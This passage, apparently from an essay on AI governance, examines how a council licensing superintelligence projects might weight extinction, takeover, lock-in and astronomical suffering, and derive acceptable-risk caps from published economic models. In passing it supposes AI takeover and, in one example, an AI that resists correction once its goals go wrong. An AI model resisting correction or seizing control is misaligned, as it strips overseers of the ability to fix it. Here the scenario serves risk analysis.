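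MacAskill and Assadi reject both the rule and the assumption, and they illustrate the problem with a world government. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut that chance to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the expected values are

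$$\text{without the government: } 0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$$

$$\text{with the government: } 1 \times 0.95 = 0.95$$

Maxipok recommends the government, because a 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe. Expected value favours doing without it. MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts:

$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it, x is the action and b is doing nothing useful. Forming the government adds 0.01 by lowering the risk of extinction and subtracts 0.05 by making the future poorer, a net loss of 0.04. Under Maxipok, only the gain counts. The government would be worth forming if it removed a risk greater than 5%.

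### Is the future all or nothing?

One argument for Dichotomy compares good societies to objects near a planet, which either escape its gravity or fall all the way in. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will keep improving until it achieves 90%. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Great wealth would not solve this. Very rich people may run out of selfish uses for money and spend the rest on their ideals, but some selfish wishes have no limit, such as living as long as possible, and some people might spend the money on mistaken ideals, such as building endless temples to their favourite god.

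Another argument is that a near-best future may be easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, safe and wonderfully happy, with nature restored and hardly any suffering. Few people would give up this future for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. If the best possible future is not much better than this utopia, most decent futures will be close to the best. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be. A solar system full of beings in agony could always be made worse by adding more of them, so bad futures would still vary enormously in how bad they are.

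The remaining argument supports the opposite conclusion. Its premise is that the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than nearly all the others, so any civilisation that failed to find it, or didn't want it, would achieve almost nothing by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But research on the senses suggests that feelings grow much more slowly than the stimuli that cause them. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, and point out that different groups might divide the stars among themselves. If one group used its share superbly and the others wasted theirs, the future could have any fraction of the best possible value.

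Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this argument targets a stronger claim than Maxipok depends on. Cotton-Barratt says that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker version of Dichotomy much more plausible. On this version, most of the things that could be locked in and would move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, which would make them existential catastrophes in their own right. Cotton-Barratt accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

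The point about rules of thumb applies well to a licensing body, whose officials also need something they can apply consistently. The weaker Dichotomy is harder to assess, because Cotton-Barratt presents it as an intuition. If it is right, nearly every lasting outcome on the list deserves a weight above 0.9 and an unweighted list would work almost as well, whereas if MacAskill and Assadi are right, the weights could take any value.

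If every loss were weighted by its size, a 20% chance of locking in a 5% loss would use up a whole 1% budget. Drafters can avoid this by listing only outcomes that pass the 50% test and weighting those. The weight would still jump at the cut-off, but from 0 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1. The council would have to consider smaller permanent losses, such as the one under the world government, outside the budget.

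### Defining the weight

Let V(G) be the value of a good future, V(X) the value of the world after extinction and V(i) the value of outcome i. The weight of the outcome is

$$w_i = \frac{V(G) - V(i)}{V(G) - V(X)}$$

The weight of outcome i is what humanity loses if i happens instead of a good future, divided by what it loses from extinction. A good future therefore has a weight of 0 and extinction has a weight of 1. If a good future (G) is worth 100 and extinction (X) is worth 0, a dictatorship worth 30 has a weight of 70/100, or 0.7.

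An outcome worse than extinction has a value below V(X), so the numerator is larger than the denominator and the weight is greater than 1. A future of widespread torment worth −50 would have a weight of 150/100, or 1.5. The formula has no upper limit on the weight.

The choice of G affects every weight. If drafters set G to the best physically possible future, and the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest, the common-sense utopia might get a weight of 0.999. Assessors would then have to treat a world of free and happy people as almost as bad as extinction. Hardly anyone would accept such a rule, so G should be a future that most citizens would recognise as good. Some futures will be better than G and get negative weights. The drafters should raise those weights to zero, because otherwise a developer could offset a risk of extinction by promising a small chance of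 paradise.

### Three ways to find the numbers

Health economists face a similar problem when they score illnesses on a scale from death (0) to full health (1). In the standard gamble method, an interviewer describes an illness and asks a person to choose between living with it and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the options equally attractive. If that happens at p = 0.8, the illness scores 0.8.

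The same question works for futures. Someone could choose between a permanent dictatorship for certain and a gamble with a probability p of a good future and 1 − p of extinction. If they are indifferent between the two, the dictatorship is worth p and its weight is 1 − p. The weight is the highest risk of extinction a person would accept to escape the outcome. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 70% gives the dictatorship a weight of 0.7.

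For an illness worse than death, this gamble fails, because the person would choose the treatment even if it were certain to kill. The interviewer therefore makes death the sure option and offers a treatment that brings full health with probability p and the terrible illness otherwise. If death scores 0 and full health scores 1, the illness scores −p/(1 − p) at the point of indifference. Applied to futures, the weight is

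$$w = 1 + \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

| Chance of a good future needed to risk the terrible one | Weight of the terrible future |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

Few people have a settled view on whether they need a 99% or a 99.9% chance, yet the answer changes the weight tenfold. Health economists often compress negative scores so that none falls below −1, which stops a few extreme answers from dominating the average. The same adjustment would limit every weight on this scale to 2. That would be convenient for the council, but it would use a technical adjustment to settle one of the main things people disagree about.

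The gambles people accept reflect their attitude to risk as well as their attitude to the outcome. In straw polls, MacAskill and Assadi found that people generally refused a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, and they note that a simple desire not to die could explain the refusal. People who dislike gambling with survival accept only a small risk of extinction to escape a dictatorship, so their answers make the dictatorship look milder than they think it is.

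A person trade-off replaces the gamble with a choice between groups, so no one has to imagine gambling with their own life. An interviewer might ask how many people a programme would have to save from lifelong tyranny to do as much good as one that saved a million lives. An answer of two million implies a weight of 0.5. But the question covers only people who would be alive to suffer either harm, so it leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. A version about probabilities suits a risk budget better because it involves the same exchange that the budget will make. The interviewer would ask how large a cut in the risk of permanent dictatorship would be as good as a cut of one percentage point in the risk of extinction. An answer of two percentage points again implies a weight of 0.5.

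Experts could instead estimate the fraction of value lost. Suppose that AI systems take over the reachable universe and leave people comfortable on Earth. An expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the AIs' civilisation is worthless and a 40% chance that it is half as good as a human one would have been. Ignoring the Earth's tiny share, the weight is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

This method lets a critic see the reasoning and challenge each number. But the expert has assumed that value depends on the whole universe, and someone who cares mainly about people alive today would reject the calculation regardless of the numbers.

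### What people say when researchers ask

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version of Parfit's thought experiment on the public. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The table gives the share who chose the gap between the second and third, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

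| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes with no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Humanity enjoys a very long utopia unless it dies out | 77% | 67% | 77% |

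These answers imply weights. Anyone who thinks the step from no catastrophe to 80% deaths is larger than the step from 80% deaths to extinction believes that the catastrophe does more than half the damage of extinction, which gives it a weight above 0.5. About three-quarters of the British respondents took that view without further prompting, even though the survivors could recover. When the researchers promised a utopia, about three-quarters gave answers that implied a weight below 0.5. The number of deaths was the same in both versions, so the difference came from V(G). Schubert and colleagues also found that people who work on reducing existential risk consistently judged extinction uniquely bad, so a council would get different weights from these experts than from the public.

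The formula assumes that extinction is worse than a good future, which some people may not believe. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that asked whether extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% called it bad, 7–9% called it good and the rest said neither. If someone thinks extinction is neither better nor worse than a good future, the formula's denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Some respondents who didn't call extinction bad may have been comparing it with the future they expected, and might answer differently if the question described a good one. Participants also thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, so drafters need to say which kind scores 1.

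Small changes in an interview can greatly change such answers. Coleman and colleagues asked a thousand Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. A weighting survey would need to test several question orders and wordings, and the council should distrust any weight that depended on a particular one.

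Surveys of AI risk do not provide these weights. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked about 120 AI experts and 400 American voters to rate the impact of 18 dangers on a 100-point slider from "negligible" to "catastrophic". One danger was an AI dystopia, in which AI overtakes governments and imposes a system most people find unacceptable. Experts who rated dystopia as severe also tended to rate extinction as severe (correlation 0.73), as did voters (0.66). This does not show that they considered the two equally bad, because the correlation would have been perfect even if every expert had rated dystopia exactly 30 points below extinction. The slider also stopped at "catastrophic", so a respondent who gave extinction the top score could not rate anything as worse.

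People clearly tend to give suffering more weight than happiness. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who generally thought that a population needs more happy people than unhappy ones to be good on balance. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, which campaigns on the subject, cites a pilot study in which 172 people said on average that they would create a new world only if it had about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. By that standard, a future in which one person in 50 was unhappy would be worse than an empty world, so its weight would be above 1. Most people would probably hesitate to apply this standard to the present world, which suggests that some participants were expressing reluctance to create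 a world at all.

Some people refuse to accept intense suffering in exchange for any amount of happiness. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and all but one said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would change their minds. In a survey of 99 people that the Center for Reducing Suffering also cites, about 45% said no number of extra happy years could persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering. These samples are small, and refusing to hurt someone differs from judging which of two worlds is better. Still, if a survey asked people how much weight to give suffering, some would certainly give it infinite weight.

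A council that polled the public would also get answers that few people would defend on reflection. Participants in experiments by Caviola and colleagues judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if the added people were slightly less miserable and so raised the average. By that reasoning, adding victims to an s-risk could make it less bad. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, their preference for the world with the better total grew stronger. A council that wants usable weights should therefore put its questions to a citizens' assembly that has time to think, rather than to a quick opinion panel.

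### Combining weights when people disagree

The simplest way to handle disagreement about weights is to average them. If a total view gives comfortable disempowerment a weight of 0.9, a person-affecting view gives it 0.2, and the council considers the views equally credible, the average is 0.55. Averaging works well enough as long as the weights lie between 0 and 1.

It breaks down for outcomes worse than extinction. Imagine two assessors who score three futures as follows.

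| Assessor | Good future | Extinction | Widespread torment | Weight of torment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives happiness and suffering equal importance | 100 | 0 | −100 | 2 |
| Gives suffering high priority | 1 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,001 |

The average weight is about 500, so the second assessor has in effect determined the result alone. This is because the weight formula treats the gap between a good future and extinction as the same size for both assessors, although the second considers it tiny. The council could instead treat the gap between the best and worst futures in the table as the same size for both, by rescaling each assessor's scores so that the good future is 1 and torment is 0. Extinction would then score 0.5 for the first assessor and 0.999 for the second, averaging about 0.75, and the combined weight of torment would be 1/(1 − 0.75), or roughly 4.

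The weight fell from 500 to 4 between the two calculations, even though nobody's moral opinions changed. MacAskill and Assadi list several such ways of putting moral theories on a common scale and report that philosophers have no consensus on which is correct, or even on whether the theories can be meaningfully compared.

They also show how an extreme theory can dominate the others. Suppose one theory holds that the best use of resources is ten times better than ordinary uses, and a less likely theory holds that it is a thousand times better. On some common scales, the less likely theory dominates. But a theory with a figure of a hundred thousand dominates that one, and a theory with ten billion dominates them all, because each step up gains more in stakes than it loses in credibility. The same escalation arises for torment. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about 10²² star systems are within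 reach. On a view that puts the best possible future only slightly above a happy Earth but sets no limit on badness, a hell that filled all of them would have a weight of more than 10²².

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument that would remove even that limit. It uses principles that many people find plausible to conclude that some depth of suffering is so bad that no amount of wellbeing could compensate for it. One premise is, roughly, that many lives of terrible suffering are worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad. Accepting the conclusion would make the weight in the formula infinite. Every project would then fail, however small its risk, and so would a permanent ban, since people might one day create such suffering without superintelligence.

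Using the median of the assessors' weights instead of the average would prevent any one assessor from dominating the result. If 51 of 100 assessors gave torment a weight of 3 or less, the median could not exceed 3, however high the other 49 weights were. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels, and the minority may be right.

Ranking outcomes by severity avoids having to give them numerical weights. If everyone agrees that torment is worse than extinction and extinction is worse than dictatorship, the council can compare two projects by the probability of torment, of extinction or worse, and of dictatorship or worse.

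| Probability of an outcome at least as bad as | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Torment | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Extinction | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Dictatorship | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Project A is safer on every line, so it is the better choice under any weights that respect the ranking. If B's risk of torment were only 0.05%, the ranking alone would not determine which project is better. It also does not determine whether A is safe enough to permit, and people sometimes disagree about the order, as they do about human and AI rulers.

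*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a reason to doubt that bad outcomes have a single ranking. It treats existential catastrophe as a set of end states rather than a single scale of damage, and describes each by whether people survive, what their civilisation can do and how much real influence they have. For example, people in a comfortable zoo would be alive and well supplied but powerless, while survivors of a permanent collapse might govern themselves freely in villages without medicine, and no measurement could establish which group had lost more.

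That is a reason to cap each outcome separately, as with astronomical suffering. But caps also imply weights. A council that allowed a 0.5% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment would be treating extinction as about twice as serious, without having to defend that figure. Separate caps can also allow too much total risk. With a 0.5% cap on extinction and 1% caps on disempowerment, lock-in and concentration of power, a project could pass with a combined risk of almost 3.5%. A weighted sum is better for these four outcomes, because a reasonable person can place them on one scale even if their exact positions are debatable. Astronomical suffering should keep its separate cap, because its plausible weights range from 2 to infinity.

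### Weighting Christiano's estimates

Christiano's 2023 figures, which add up to a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future, show how much the weights matter in practice. They divide into three parts that do not overlap: a 20% chance that most people die, an 11% chance of an AI takeover that most people survive, and a 15% chance of other permanent damage. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the total is

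$$20\% \times 1 + 11\% \times 0.9 + 15\% \times 0.5 = 37.4\%$$

The result means that the whole set of dangers is as bad as a 37.4% chance of extinction. It is no longer the probability of any event, and it depends on the weights chosen.

| Moral or factual assumption | Most people die (20%) | Takeover with most surviving (11%) | Other permanent damage (15%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
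| The example above | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 37.4% |
| Only mass death matters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Comfortable survivors lose little | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 25.2% |
| Cotton-Barratt's weaker Dichotomy holds | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 44.7% |
| Every listed outcome counts in full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| Life under an AI takeover is worse than extinction | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 49.5% |

The highest total is about two and a half times the lowest. Forecasters disagree far more about probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For these outcomes, a council with limited time would do better to spend it on the probabilities than on the weights.

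Even the weight of 1 in the first column is questionable, because Christiano was estimating the chance of the death of most people, not of everyone. Nine of the 20 percentage points come from disasters other than takeover, and humanity might recover from some of those. If humanity always recovered, someone with a total view might give these disasters a weight of 0.1, which would lower the example's total from 37.4% to 29.3%. Someone with a person-affecting view would give them a much higher weight, because the same people would die whether or not humanity recovered.

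Torment is the exception to the narrow range. Suppose one of the 15 percentage points of other damage were for a future of widespread torment. A weight of 10 would raise the total to 46.9%. A weight of 1,000 would raise it to more than 1,000%, and that one point would account for over 96% of the total.

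## How each added outcome changes the threshold

Counting more outcomes against the same risk budget leaves less of it for each one. Whether a council should raise its threshold to compensate depends on where the threshold came from.

### Fixed and derived thresholds

A council might fix its threshold in advance, perhaps by copying a figure from another industry or by settling on 1% because that was the highest number all its members would agree to. Every outcome it then adds makes the threshold harder to meet. In the opening example, adding a 0.9% chance of permanent disempowerment to a 0.6% chance of extinction turned a pass into a fail. Choosing a threshold this way leaves the council with no basis for deciding whether to raise it to 2%.

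A derived threshold comes from comparing what people could gain from superintelligence with what they could lose. Suppose the council chose 1% because it thought a future without superintelligence would be worth 99% as much as a good future with it. Permitting a project then makes sense only if its risks destroy less than 1% of the good future's value in expectation. If disempowerment has a weight of 1, the example project destroys 1.5%, so people would do better on average if the council refused. Raising the threshold to 2% would be a mistake, because listing disempowerment does not make superintelligence more valuable. The threshold stays at 1%, and a 0.9% chance of disempowerment leaves only 0.1% for extinction.

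Regulators have one good reason to raise a fixed threshold when they add outcomes to it. If the threshold covers only extinction, they may have set it low to leave a margin for harms they had not listed. For example, regulators who would tolerate a total risk of 3% but expect other harms to account for 2% might allow only 1% for extinction. Once they list the other harms, they should raise the threshold to 3%, or they will count those harms twice.

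### Three models that count only extinction

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, derives a threshold from the life expectancy of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has roughly 40 years left. A successful superintelligence might develop medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

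$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 97\%$$

Bostrom also gives a general version:

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

Here *m* is the yearly death rate and *q* is the quality of life. The subscript 0 means before superintelligence, and 1 means after it. If life became both longer and twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

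The only loss in this model is the immediate death of everyone. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave survivors, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%, and plausibly 100%. Whether it reaches 100% depends on how long the survivors live. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average. If the other half lived for 1,400 years, the average across everyone would be 700 years, far more than the 40 expected without superintelligence. If they lived for only 40 years, the average would be 20, and a certain takeover would be worse than no superintelligence. The model doesn't count the survivors' loss of freedom in either case.

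*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) measures the benefits of AI mainly in consumption. It supposes that AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of total wellbeing without AI to total wellbeing with it. This threshold depends heavily on risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The threshold is 35% when risk aversion is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3.

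The threshold falls so steeply because wellbeing has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With risk aversion of 2, this puts the average American at six-sevenths of the ceiling. Even infinite wealth could then raise wellbeing by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that anyway. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would therefore justify a risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives raise the threshold more because each extra year adds a full year of wellbeing. If AI also halved the death rate, the threshold at a risk aversion of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. This is a large part of why Bostrom's threshold is so much higher.

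Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach the strictest result. They assume that an AI takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, that people discount future wellbeing by 3% a year, and that risk aversion is 1.5. An ideal planner would then accept a one-off extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. On these assumptions, people today already enjoy more than 99% of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could bring, so even much faster growth adds very little. With risk aversion of 1, wellbeing has no upper limit and the threshold rises to 45%. The 0.28% figure comes from the main calculation, which does not include longer lives.

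| Model | Benefit of superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk that everyone dies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| Bostrom, smaller gain | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | 10% growth instead of 2% | 4.9% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | The same growth, and half the death rate | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1 | 30% growth instead of 1.75% | 45% |
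| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5 | 30% growth instead of 1.75% | 0.28% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic because it fits studies of individual choices. They admit that nobody knows whether people's attitude to spreading spending over time also describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They also observe that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the decision, and these people seem exceptionally willing to gamble.

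The highest threshold in the table is almost 350 times the lowest, although every row is for the same outcome. Growiec and Prettner define "p(doom)" to include permanent disempowerment, but they assign a value only to extinction in their calculation. A council that applied the 0.28% to everything in their definition would be assuming that disempowerment is exactly as bad as extinction.

### Objections to counting only people alive today

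Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that many living people care about future generations, and about much else besides their own life expectancy. Haggstrom expects most ordinary people would find it outrageous to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and few would answer even 1%. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

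Other readers pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the simple model would justify killing 96% of humanity for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would call monstrous. Jones's model likewise counts a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people feel these are different, and that accounting for the difference could lower the thresholds.

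Bostrom replied to critics that the simple model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that it helps to work out what each part implies. He added that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. The paper also disclaims support for any particular policy. Haggstrom anticipated the defence that Bostrom was only working out what one view implies. Haggstrom thinks the passage that adopts the person-affecting view and postpones the impersonal one serves as a kind of deniability clause, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first.

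The reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that no council could adopt 97% as it stands. On an impersonal view, the answer could be very different. Bostrom mentions that his 2003 work showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, because the value lost to the delay is so small compared with the value of the whole future. In Jones's model, if AI does not lengthen lives, the threshold falls towards zero as people give more weight to the future. If AI does lengthen lives, the threshold can rise above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. The council can make the same comparison on any ethical view, though the values that go into it will change.

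### A rule for longer lists

All three models compare permission with the baseline, meaning what people could expect if the council refused. To extend the comparison to more outcomes, let V(B) be the value of the baseline and V(G) the value of a good future with superintelligence, and set the value of extinction at 0. An outcome with weight $w_i$ is then worth $(1-w_i)\,V(G)$. If the outcomes do not overlap, $p_i$ is the probability of each, and every other result is a good future, the expected value of permission is

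$$V(G)\left(1-\sum_i w_i\,p_i\right)$$

The council should permit the project if this is greater than V(B), which means that

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i < 1-\frac{V(B)}{V(G)}$$

The left side is the weighted sum of the risks, and the right side is the cap. If extinction is the only counted outcome, its weight is 1 and the rule gives the thresholds in the table above. Each new outcome adds a term on the left but does not change the cap, so it reduces the extinction risk that the rule allows. For someone who thinks that life without superintelligence would be just as good, the cap is zero, which amounts to the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

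Growiec and Prettner's results for delayed disasters illustrate the rule. In their example, an AI has good goals at first but resists correction when they later go wrong, and humanity dies out after 50 years. With a discount rate of 3%, the years after extinction hold about 22% of the future's value, so this outcome has a weight of about 0.22. A cap of 0.28% therefore allows it a probability of just over 1.2%, which matches Growiec and Prettner's limit of about 1.2%. Certain extinction would be acceptable only with a weight below 0.0028, so it would have to be at least 196 years away. With a discount rate of 1%, it would have to be 613 years away. A council that chose a discount rate for economic reasons would therefore also be deciding how much the deaths of later generations count.

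Bostrom's numbers, combined with invented probabilities, can illustrate how the threshold changes as the list of bad outcomes grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment in which people live for 40 years, as they would have anyway, and a 20% chance of a locked-in regime that rations medicine so that people live for 700 years. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of astronomical suffering with a weight of 11, meaning it is bad enough to cancel out ten good futures.

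| Outcome added | Value in years of life | Weight | Probability | Charge to the budget | Room left for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 97.1% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40 | 0.97 | 10% | 9.7 points | 87.4% |
| Value lock-in | 700 | 0.5 | 20% | 10 points | 77.4% |
| Astronomical suffering | −14,000 | 11 | 1% | 11 points | 66.4% |

The cap on the weighted sum is 97.1% in every row, but the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls by almost a third. Suffering is the least likely of the three added outcomes but uses the most of the budget. If its weight were 1,001, as it was for one assessor in the example about combining weights, a 0.1% chance of it would use up the whole budget even if the project could cause no other disaster.

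This is another reason to keep astronomical suffering out of the sum and give it its own cap, which would leave 77.4 points for extinction in the example. That cap should apply to the increase over the baseline, which is the chance of astronomical suffering without superintelligence. If the baseline were 0.2%, a flat cap of 0.1% would block a project that reduced the chance to 0.15%.

Adding an outcome matters most when the cap is low, so a council with a strict cap has to be especially careful about which outcomes it lists. For example, a project might have a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 0.5% chance of disempowerment. If the council counts extinction in full and gives disempowerment a weight of 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.35%. Under Growiec and Prettner's cap of 0.28%, the project passes if only extinction counts but fails if disempowerment counts too. Under Jones's cap of 4.9%, it passes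 either way.

The council must also use one scale of value throughout. If only years of life matter, a guardian that gives everyone 1,400 healthy years has a weight of 0, even if nobody can remove it. A citizens' assembly might give it a weight of 0.5 because its members value freedom. The council could not simply combine that weight with Bostrom's 97%, because people who value freedom may also think that 40 free years are worth more than 40 years under a guardian. That would raise the value of the baseline and lower the cap.

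### What would happen without superintelligence

It is tempting to treat the baseline as safe, since refusing permission looks like doing nothing. Suppose that a good future with superintelligence is worth 100 and a free and peaceful future without it is worth 95. A council that took peace and freedom for granted would set the cap at 5%. But over the centuries that a ban might last, there could be a 5% chance of extinction from engineered viruses or nuclear war, and a 5% chance of a permanent world tyranny worth 30. The baseline is then worth

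$$0.90\times 95 + 0.05\times 30 + 0.05\times 0 = 87$$

and the cap is 13%. A project with a weighted risk of 10% would fail under the first cap and pass under the second. It is worth 90 in expectation, so refusing it would make the future worse on average.

The baseline risk of a world without superintelligence should include tyranny, partly because refusing to allow superintelligence could help cause it. Bostrom warns that governments might build a powerful apparatus of control to enforce a pause, and that an exemption for national security could shift AI work to the military and make a coup easier. AI weaker than superintelligence could also disempower people gradually or help a dictator replace disloyal soldiers. If assessors counted every route to tyranny against a project but assumed that a world without superintelligence had none, they would overstate the risk the project adds.

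The amount that extinction from other causes adds is open to dispute. Growiec and Prettner think natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might cut this by a factor of 10 or 100. Starting from 300,000 years, that means a risk of very roughly 0.3% to 3% a century. They think AI without guaranteed alignment is far more dangerous. The other dangers count in favour of superintelligence only if it would reduce them. An asteroid that it could not deflect would threaten both futures, so assessors should include it in V(G) as well as V(B).

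A worse baseline gives a higher cap, so developers have an incentive to make the baseline worse. A developer could release weaker but dangerous AI and then argue that only superintelligence could protect people from it. The council can limit this by assuming, when it estimates the baseline, that governments take the other sensible precautions available to them, such as tighter controls on laboratories that handle viruses. The baseline should not affect the weights, which still measure each loss against a fixed good future.

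The baseline also depends on whether a refusal is permanent. Most applicants could apply again after more safety research. Suppose that launching today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. On Bostrom's figures, an immediate launch gives people 700 more years of life on average, compared with 40 under a permanent ban. Waiting a little over nine years before launching gives them about 910, because the risk falls to 19%, even though around a fifth of people die in the meantime.

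Bostrom's formulas imply that it is worth waiting until the risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. At 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. If research reduced the risk by 5% a year, the threshold would be 32%, and if it made no progress the threshold would return to 97%. The same assumptions about longevity can therefore support very different thresholds, depending on whether the alternative is a ban or a delay.

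Other assumptions change how long to wait. With a 20% risk today and research that cuts it by 10% a year, the optimal wait in the appendix tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. It falls to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and rises to 1.1 years if people are moderately risk-averse as well. Progress in ordinary medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. If it gave people 200 more years without superintelligence, even the threshold against a permanent ban would fall from 97% to 86%.

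A project that beats a permanent ban may still be far riskier than it needs to be. With risk aversion of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 45%, but would also give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk. Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, using the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. A council should therefore compare the project with the same project after more spending on safety before it grants permission.

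### When an outcome is missing from the list

If assessors count only extinction as a bad outcome, V(G) is the average value of all futures in which humanity survives, including those with tyranny or lock-in. Bostrom's 1,400 years can represent a good future only if nearly all survivors can expect to live that long.

Suppose the baseline is worth 87 and a good future 100, as before, and lock-in is worth 50, which gives it a weight of 0.5. Project A has a 5% chance of extinction and project B a 10% chance, and both have a 10% chance of lock-in. The council should permit project A, which is worth 90 in expectation, but not project B, which is worth 85.

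| How the council treats lock-in | Project A: risk counted and cap | Project B: risk counted and cap | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists it and sets V(G) at 100 | 10% against 13% | 15% against 13% | A passes, B fails |
| Leaves it off the list and lowers V(G) | 5% against 8.2% | 10% against 7.9% | A passes, B fails |
| Ignores it altogether | 5% against 13% | 10% against 13% | Both pass |
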